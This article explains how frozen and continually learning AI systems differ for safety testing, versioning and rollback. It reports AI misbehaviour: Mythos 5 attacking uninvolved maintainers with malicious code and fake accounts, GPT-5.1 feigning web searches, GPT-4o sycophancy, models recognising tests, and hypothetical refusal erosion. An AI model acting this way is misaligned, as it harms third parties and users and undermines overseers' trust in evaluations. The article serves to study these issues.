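# Frozen and Continually Learning AI Systems: How Learning After Release Affects Safety

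## Where a deployed AI system can store what it learns

A language model is a computer program that takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces text in reply. Its behavior depends mostly on its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most companies train a model, stop changing its weights, test it and then release it, so the public uses the same weights that the testers examined. A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while people use it. Continual learning is lasting or accumulating change in a system's behavior that comes from its experience after release. A system built around a frozen model can still learn continually if it stores what it learns outside the weights. How well a test made before release still reflects the system's behavior a month later depends a good deal on where the system stores what it learns.

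### From training to release

Developers first collect and filter examples, largely from the internet. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of these examples, gradually adjusting its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any task. Developers then post-train the base model to make it useful. They train it further on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning) and reward the outputs they want while penalizing the ones they don't (reinforcement learning). They typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so some of the testing happens before the weights are final.

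The tests that matter most for release use a fixed copy of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company takes snapshots of a model at various points in training, and that the published results come from the final snapshots unless the card states otherwise. Such a snapshot is usually called a checkpoint. It is a saved copy of the model's weights that a developer can test, serve to users and later restore. Tests made before release, called pre-deployment evaluations, look at capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). As an example of a capability, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. As an example of a propensity, it found the model less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

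The weights stay fixed after release, and answering a question, a step known as inference, uses them without changing them. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and that an updated version gets a new ID. The guarantee does not cover the software around the model, such as the program that routes requests and the classifiers that screen for dangerous content. This software can change, and Anthropic acknowledges that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behavior.

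A deployed AI system includes more than its model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. These other parts can change what a system does even when the model is the same. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users.

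### Context and memory

A frozen model gets the details of a job through its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at once. In a chat, the software adds each message and reply to a running text and feeds all of it back to the model at the next turn, so the tenth answer can reflect the second question. A session is one continuous interaction that shares a context window. Context windows have become large. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 with a default window of one million tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Anthropic, 2026).

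A memory store is a set of files or a database outside the weights where the system saves information for later sessions. Typically, the software copies part of the store into the context window when a session starts, or the model looks up an entry when a task requires it. Either way, the model processes the information as input, and adding to the store does not change the weights.

### The state of a system

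Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), sort AI systems by the place where such adaptation happens. They start from a short formula. A system given an input $x$ draws its output $y$ from a probability distribution:

$$y \sim p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

The dot stands for any output the system could generate, and $z_{s,t}$ is the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$. The probability of each output depends on the current state and input. After each turn, an update rule changes the state based on the input, the output and any feedback from the environment. The environment is everything outside the system, including users and other programs.

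On this account, learning is a change in $z$ that alters the odds of different outputs for the same $x$. Language models pick their outputs partly at random, so two different answers to one question do not show that anything has changed. A system has learned if the mix of its answers, measured over many tries, has shifted.

The system's full state is far too large to inspect, and most of its parts don't correspond to any recognizable behavior. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarize it as a behavioral profile of the system's capabilities and propensities, and propose testing how that profile changes over time. The profile excludes single facts, such as a customer's billing record, and the tools and permissions a system has in a given setting.

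### One correction at four levels

Suppose a programming team requires the name of every function that reads from its database to begin with "fetch". A coding assistant names such a function "getOrders", and a developer on the team tells it the rule. Where the assistant stores this correction, if anywhere, depends on which of four kinds of system it is.

**No adaptation.** The state contains the weights and a fixed configuration, and it never changes, so $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ at every turn of every session. If the developer writes the rule into a request, the assistant will probably follow it there, since the rule is then part of $x$. But the system does not store the rule, so the next request that leaves it out is exactly as likely to produce a "get" name as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues use "frozen" only for this kind of system. The word usually describes any model whose weights do not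 change, which includes the models in the next two kinds of system.

**Learning within a session.** Now the state also contains the earlier turns. The correction is in the context window, so the assistant can apply it to every function it writes that afternoon. A colleague in a separate session still gets "get" names, and so does the first developer in a new session the next morning. The correction can also be lost before the session ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has a command that condenses a long conversation to free up room, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* warns that this may drop an instruction given only in conversation.

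**Learning through an external store.** The state gains a memory store that persists across sessions. Claude Code has two kinds. The first, auto memory, consists of notes that the assistant writes for itself from corrections and preferences. It does not write one every session, so it may not record the naming rule. If it does, the note stays on that developer's machine and applies only to that project. The second is a file called CLAUDE.md, which people usually write themselves, though they can also ask the assistant to add a line. The whole team shares a project's CLAUDE.md along with the code, and Anthropic lists naming conventions among the things to put in it. If the rule is in that file, every teammate's assistant starts each session with it.

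A system can start with a rule in its memory and still not follow it. Anthropic describes both kinds of memory as context rather than enforced configuration, and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially when instructions are vague or conflict. How much a system benefits from its notes also depends on its weights. When Anthropic gave two of its models file-based memory for the card game Slay the Spire, Claude Fable 5's performance improved three times more than that of the older Opus 4.8.

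**Learning in the weights.** At this level, experience changes the model's weights, which the other three levels leave unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues define it slightly more broadly, as any change to the system's parameters in response to experience after release. They count changes to how an agent's components fit together as well as changes to weights.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into reward signals, and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if the results are good. A cycle takes about five hours.

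This process doesn't record the naming rule explicitly. The developer's complaint would be one weak training signal among many, and feedback from another team that insists on "get" would counteract it, so the model probably wouldn't learn the rule. Anything the model did learn from the combined feedback would affect everyone who uses the new checkpoint, including people who never corrected anything. Training can also target a narrower group of users. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, and a version for this one team could well learn the rule.

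Weight updates also differ from notes in how they can affect safety. A model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its programming skill. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) stresses that nothing keeps the two separate, so a model that learns aggressively during deployment might gradually overwrite the patterns that made it safe. A note about function names leaves those patterns unchanged, although a note with other contents could still change how the system behaves.

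Real products combine these levels. A retrained model still has a context window and may also have a memory store, so one correction can end up in the weights, the context and the memory store at once.

### New versions and fine-tuning on request

Weights also change in two more familiar ways that Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude from continual learning: the release of a new version and fine-tuning that a user requests. For example, the programming team could choose some of its own code, have a model trained on it once, and then use the resulting weights unchanged. The naming rule might well end up in those weights. But a person decided to make the change and chose the data, and there is one clear moment after which somebody can test the result. This kind of fine-tuning therefore lacks what the paper calls "continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience."

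The line between continual learning and ordinary updates is less sharp than the definition suggests, because ordinary updates also draw on experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers who gather feedback after release and improve their systems through repeated fine-tuning, with capabilities accumulating from round to round. Composer is close to the border because each checkpoint is tested before release, like a new version, and the model is frozen between updates. But Composer is updated several times a day, and it makes more sense to count it as continual learning because users' reactions drive those changes. A yearly release that draws on the same kind of feedback differs mainly in frequency and in how much human judgment is involved.

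### Five properties of a change

Systems that store what they learn at the same level can still differ in risk. A private note and a company-wide instruction file are both external stores, but a mistake in the instruction file affects far more people. Five properties help distinguish such cases: how long a change lasts, how many users share it, whether it is bounded, whether people can read it, and whether they can undo it.

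| | Correction in a session | Note in auto memory | Line in a shared CLAUDE.md | Composer's retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Persists** | Until the session ends, or sooner | Until someone or the assistant edits or deletes it | Until someone edits or deletes it | Until later training overwrites it |
| **Shared by** | One developer | One machine, one project | The whole team | Everyone who uses the checkpoint |
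| **Limit in advance** | Size of the context window | Only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index load at the start | Recommended length of under 200 lines | Tests follow each update; they do not cap it beforehand |
| **Readable** | Yes, as text | Yes, as text | Yes, as text | No |
| **Undone by** | Opening a new session | Deleting the note | Removing the line | Restoring an earlier checkpoint |

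The third row needs the most care. A bounded update limits in advance how far the system can move from its tested state. The table's limits on context and memory restrict only the amount of text, and one sentence can change an assistant's behavior more than a hundred pages of build instructions. Composer's tests check for significant regressions after the new weights exist. They may catch a bad update, but many small changes that each pass can still add up to a large one.

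A legible update is one that people can read and check. Plain text is only partly legible. Anyone who opens the memory folder can see that the assistant has recorded the "fetch" rule for function names, and can correct the note if it is wrong, but the note doesn't show them how the assistant will apply the rule to a case the team never thought of. If the assistant stores the rule in its weights instead, nobody can open a checkpoint and read it.

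Rollback means undoing a change by restoring an earlier checkpoint, memory state or configuration. This is easy for a note, but rolling back weights also removes everything useful the model has learned since the earlier checkpoint. Neither kind of rollback undoes what the system has already done. If the team drops its rule and deletes the note, the project is still full of functions that begin with "fetch", and an assistant that reads the existing code before adding to it may well keep using the prefix.

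## Why a test of a frozen model stays informative after release

A developer who tests a model in May wants to know how it will behave for users in August. The developer can infer this from the test only if the released model is the one that was tested and the test inputs represent real use. Freezing the weights keeps the model the same but doesn't make the test inputs realistic.

A formula for the failure rate shows how the premises fit together. Let $f_w(x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $w$ fails on input $x$, and let $D(x)$ be the share of all inputs that are $x$. The overall failure rate is then

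$$r(w, D) = \sum_x D(x)\, f_w(x)$$

A test estimates this rate for the tested weights and the testers' mix of inputs, while the rate users experience depends on the deployed weights and their own mix. If the weights and settings stay the same, so does $f_w$, and only a change in the mix can change the rate. Because $x$ includes everything in the context window, long sessions and memory change the mix $D$ but not $f_w$.

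Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists what is needed to infer from a test how a model will behave in use: enough trials, inputs that represent deployment, and good behavior that extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. The list doesn't require that the model stay the same, but a frozen model always meets that condition. The AI researcher Stephanie Chan points out in a keynote abstract, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static base model.

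### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose testers send a coding assistant 3,000 requests, drawn at random from the kind of work it will do, and it never produces the failure they are looking for. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of $N$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^N$. To get a 95% upper bound, set that probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

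The bound is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives a shortcut called the rule of three. Since $-\ln(0.05)$ is close to 3, the bound after $N$ clean trials is roughly $3/N$. Smaller tests give much weaker bounds. In *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 clean episodes of a simulated control task are enough to conclude that the failure rate is below 5%, but with only 90% confidence.

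If people use the assistant a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 failures a day. This is an upper limit. The assistant may fail far less often, or never, and 3,000 trials are too few to distinguish these cases. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about three million trials without a failure.

Kaur treats the same problem as a shift in the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose the model fails either once in 1,000 prompts or half as often. If it passes all 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, the odds of the worse rate are multiplied by 0.77, which is very weak evidence. With 3,000 prompts, Kaur's formula gives 0.22, a substantial shift. But suppose the worse rate is one failure in 100,000 prompts and the alternative is again half that. Then 3,000 prompts without a failure multiply the odds of the worse rate by only 0.985, even though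 that rate would mean ten failures a day at a million daily uses.

Each step of the calculation needs its own assumption. The 0.1% bound holds only if the trials are independent and the grader catches every failure. If the 3,000 requests are 30 requests reworded a hundred times each, they may count for little more than 30 trials, and the bound rises to about 10%. The rule in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* has a similar problem. It lets an AI agent act unattended after a human has approved ten actions, but those actions are not independent, and the agent took them while a person was checking.

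The bound also covers only the kinds of failure that testers know to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tries to bound the rest, using the number of failure types seen exactly once. A large number suggests that other types remain unseen. The researchers repeatedly sample 3,000 sessions from a fixed pool of 4,961, so they can compute the true chance of an unseen failure and compare it with the bound.

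The bound from the test applies to real use only if the test inputs are representative of what users send and the model treats a tester's request as it would treat the same request from a user.

The upper limit on the failure rate measured at release applies later only if the weights stay the same, and an update changes them. After an update, the 3,000 clean trials still describe the old weights, but they don't limit how often the new ones might fail. The update may well have made the model safer, but nobody can tell from the old test. Even a perfect test of the old model's behavior couldn't establish how it will behave after an update, because two models that answer every prompt identically can answer differently after the same update.

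Testers can also reuse old measurements of a frozen model when the way people use it changes. In a made-up example, suppose a model fails on 0.01% of ordinary requests and 1% of requests about computer security, and that security makes up 1% of use. The overall failure rate is about 0.02%. If security grows to 10% of use, the overall rate rises to about 0.11%. Testers who track the share of each kind of request can calculate this without running another test, provided the requests within each group stay similar. Once the weights change, they have to measure both failure rates again.

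Failure rates change while a model is in service. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior across OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The typical variation during one model's time in service was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Changes in users' requests may not fully explain this, since OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions and other settings during that time.

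### Barez's expiring evaluations

Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in January 2026, uses the example of a government safety institute to explain why freezing a model is useful. The institute tests a model M and writes a report, and then the developer releases M. The report describes the model people use because M hasn't changed since the test. If the model's weights change as it learns from users, people get M′, then M″ and so on, while the report still describes M.

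Barez's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that updates its weights when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Barez calls this scenario capability drift. Nobody intended the change, but the original evaluation now understates what CodeBot can do.

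In another scenario, refusal erosion, CodeBot's propensity to refuse changes. Some users object when CodeBot refuses a request, and many of them are honest, such as security professionals who need the code to test a client's defenses. If the updates reward whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns to give way after objections, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less often. A criminal who makes the same objection is then more likely to get the code, because CodeBot learned to give way from conversations with honest users.

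Both scenarios are hypothetical, and Barez doesn't measure either effect. Whether refusals would erode depends on how the developer designs the updates. A developer could reward appropriate refusals, or test each new checkpoint before serving it, as Cursor does with Composer. Barez also thinks that continual learning at scale is still some way off for the most capable models, but urges regulators to start planning now for limits on drift and repeated certification. The scenarios are plausible because ordinary use is enough to make the model behave differently from how it did in testing, even without an attacker or a mistake by the developer.

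Keeping a model fixed doesn't correct an evaluation that was wrong on release day, so Barez is too generous in saying that the evaluation of the frozen version of CodeBot stays valid until the next release.

### A fixed model, badly tested

A test can go wrong if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it which ones came from evaluations. It flagged between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it flagged involved schoolwork or users informally trying out the model.

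Other models can also tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models through a similar exercise with 746 transcripts. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models studied, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones by the model's internal activity.

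A model that can recognize a test when asked may still behave the same way in tests and in real use. The evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behavior. But it also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

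In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to their software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often various models would do something similar, and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and the newer Opus 5.5 never did.

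That may be a great improvement in alignment, but the newer Anthropic models also reasoned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 did so in 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the decline came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

A model that recognizes a test might instead behave worse than it would in real use, because it treats its surroundings as fake. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning described the results from its tools as fabricated. They were indeed fabricated, so the model might behave better on the real internet. However, Mythos 5 had described its targets in July as simulated when they were real people. Partly for this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even when a model's reasoning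 describes the situation as a simulation.

These doubts also apply to a company's overall case for the safety of its models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, and listed as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if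 there were one.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their text, though it made no redactions. Still, their reasoning is relevant to freezing a model's weights. If a model is safe mainly because of what it can't do, that reason for considering it safe holds only while its capabilities stay limited. Freezing the weights helps keep them limited, although better tools can still make a frozen model more capable. If capabilities drift in the way Barez describes, the reason could stop holding without a new release.

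Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is more pessimistic about the methods themselves. She says there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks. A test at the point of release also comes too late for dangers that arise earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives the theft of a model's weights and misuse by a company's own staff as examples, and calls pre-deployment testing likely necessary but insufficient.

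### Testing the same model again

A model that learns in its weights can also recognize tests, so these problems are no reason to prefer it to a frozen one. In a third CodeBot scenario, learning makes the problem worse because the model learns to recognize the signs of an evaluation and becomes more cautious when it sees them. A frozen model can't learn from its evaluations in this way, and testers can retest it when they have a better method.

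The UK AI Security Institute did this with Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the moment just before the model submitted its malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work, adding signs that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they let the model continue with simulated tools. Even with 16 such edits, it continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. When they asked it directly, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person.

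The original test revealed none of this, but the findings apply to every copy of Mythos 5 in service because all the copies have the same weights. The findings may not apply to the whole product, since the researchers had turned off the classifiers that normally screen for cyberattacks.

Williams and colleagues make tests more realistic by taking real conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 flagged these conversations as tests about as rarely as it flagged real ones. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates of misbehavior had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The researchers also found that their method would have exposed GPT-5.1's habit of using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, before the model was released.

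The method has also been badly wrong. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would do the same calculator trick 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so recent use seems to be a fairly good guide to use in the next few months. It is no guide to very rare disasters, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not show up in a sample of one million.

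More realistic tests don't always make a model look worse. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites an audit of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave brought measured sabotage close to zero. A test also doesn't need to remove everything that makes a model suspicious. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if a task itself causes the suspicion and real users set the same task, the model will be suspicious in deployment too, so the test still represents real use.

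Retest results are also easier to interpret when the model is fixed. If a new test of the same weights gives a different result, the difference must come from the test or from chance. Comparing Mythos 5 with its successors was harder because the weights had changed, which altered both the models' conduct and their ability to recognize a test. With a model that learns continually, every retest would have this problem unless the developer had kept the old checkpoint.

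A retest can't help people the model has already harmed, and someone has to decide to run it. Because copies of Mythos 5 are identical, any flaw a retest finds has been in every copy since release.

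## Reproducing, versioning and rolling back a released model

Test results from one copy of a frozen model apply to other copies only if the copies are identical. Engineers can check this with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters, and changing a single weight in the file produces a completely different string. Two different files are so unlikely to share a hash by chance that a match is, for practical purposes, proof that the files are identical. A safety institute could record the hash of the checkpoint it tested in May, and in August an auditor could compare it with the hash of the file on the developer's servers.

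A matching hash shows only that the weights in the file are the same as those tested. It doesn't show that the developer uses that file to answer users' requests, or that the instructions and filters around the model are the same as in the test. A mismatch is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how much has changed. The hash changes whether the developer has saved the same weights in a different file format or retrained the model so that it no longer refuses anything.

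### Pinned versions

Most customers use the model over the internet and never receive the file, so they can't compute its hash and rely on the version name instead. Pinning an application means having it request one specific version until the team decides to switch.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a fixed checkpoint. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 does, as do all Anthropic's model IDs from that generation on, though Anthropic warns that people often mistake such undated names for pointers to the latest version. But the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated checkpoint of that model. OpenAI also has aliases. According to its *Changelog*, a request for gpt-5.6 goes to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. If a company points an alias at a new checkpoint, an application that uses the alias gets a different model even though its code hasn't changed.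 Anthropic has therefore advised customers to name specific versions in finished products and keep aliases for experiments.

Customers can pin a model version only until the company retires it. Every Anthropic model ID has its own retirement schedule, and OpenAI announced shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several models in the GPT-5 series. After a retirement, customers have to move to another model and repeat their tests on it. They also can no longer rerun the old model to find out why it did something, although the developer can if it has kept the checkpoint.

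### Why the same weights give different answers

Rerunning the same checkpoint on the same input often produces a different answer. The main reason is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If $a_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}$$

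The temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token, so the same input should always give the same answer.

In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, each 4 is lost in rounding and the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. When two tokens have almost equal scores, that can change which one scores higher.

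*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that the order changes mainly because the number of requests a server is handling changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The answer one user gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, though not on what they write. A common explanation is that a chip's many processors finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, but this is mostly wrong. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time.

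The lab measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

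Both versions are true, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. But each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the texts drift further apart. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are especially vulnerable. A rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different final answer. An agent that runs commands probably has the same problem, since one different command can return different information and change what the agent does next.

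Thinking Machines Lab also fixed the problem by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. The lab had put little effort into optimizing its code, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster implementation in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

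Even then, the guarantee holds only for a given combination of chips and software. Changing the number or type of chips can change a model's answers, so anyone who wants to reproduce an output exactly years later needs the same hardware and software as well as the checkpoint.

### Reproducing an answer and reproducing a rate

Investigators sometimes need to reproduce one exact output, for instance to find the bug behind a strange reply. For most safety questions, they need the distribution of outputs, meaning how often the model produces each possible output. The failure probability $f_w(x)$ in the previous section is a property of that distribution, so it already accounts for randomness in sampling.

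Rerunning a test only once can mislead investigators. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If every run independently has that chance, a single rerun will look clean 79% of the time, and five reruns will all look clean 31% of the time. Investigators would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. A single rerun therefore can't show that the incident is irreproducible or that the model always behaves that way.

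Deterministic software doesn't help testers estimate a rate, and at temperature zero it hinders them. The 1,000 identical answers about Feynman contain no more information than one of them. Testers have to let the model's outputs vary and collect enough of them. Deterministic software is more useful for comparisons. If a developer changes one line of the standing instructions and the answer changes, the new line must be the cause, because nothing else differed.

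### When the service changes and the weights don't

The software around a checkpoint can also change what users see. Besides routers and filters, it includes the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a company puts before each conversation, and the code that picks the tokens. Anthropic tells customers that if a pinned model behaves differently, the most likely cause is an update to this infrastructure.

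In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. In a September postmortem, Anthropic blamed three separate faults in its infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected weaker responses more often than it should have. Anthropic conceded that it had taken too long to notice the faults.

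The faults were hard to spot partly because they were intermittent and overlapped. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's status notices, which say that one fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and became more frequent from August 29. A second fault affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. A user could get a poor answer, try again and get a good one, which also happens with ordinary sampling. Anthropic serves Claude on three different hardware platforms, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that outside engineers thought this added to the difficulty. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had found the causes and deployed mitigations by September 12, and closed the incident on September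 17.

All three faults were outside the weights. A hash of the checkpoint would have matched the tested version throughout, and restoring an older checkpoint on the same faulty servers wouldn't have solved the problem. To know that the public is using the system that passed the tests, a company also has to record the version of everything around the model and keep testing the live service. Because the weights were frozen, engineers could at least rule out a change in the model itself.

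### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI had the opposite problem when it came to regret an update to GPT-4o's weights. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model under the same name in the year since its launch. Developers building on GPT-4o could pin a dated version, but ChatGPT users got whichever version OpenAI was serving.

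OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made the April update. The update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, so training favored answers like those users had approved of, and people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's tendency to flatter.

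Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behavior, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. It gave the test results and the user trial more weight than the expert testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

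The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account put more emphasis on safety, including mental health and emotional over-reliance, because many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

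By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm but left the new weights in place. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. About five days passed between the start of the rollout and the end of the rollback.

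The episode is fairly strong evidence for keeping old checkpoints. OpenAI didn't need to understand why the model had become sycophantic before withdrawing it, and its second account, published several days after the rollback began, still gave only an early assessment of the cause. OpenAI also knew a good deal about how the old version behaved, since people had been using it until the previous week. But somebody first had to notice the problem, and the tests designed for that had missed it. Restoring the weights also doesn't delete what ChatGPT has saved in its memory about a user, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

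OpenAI had only one recent update to undo. Withdrawing a single lesson from a model that has kept learning is harder.

### Replaying the July incident

Investigators can use a saved checkpoint to test explanations of an incident, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did when it replayed the July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 attacked an uninvolved software maintainer. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team discovered the incident on July 28, when it noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

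The model had described its targets as simulated. Perhaps it believed this and would have stopped if it had known they were real. If so, it should attack less often when it has more evidence that the maintainer is real, which a replay can test.

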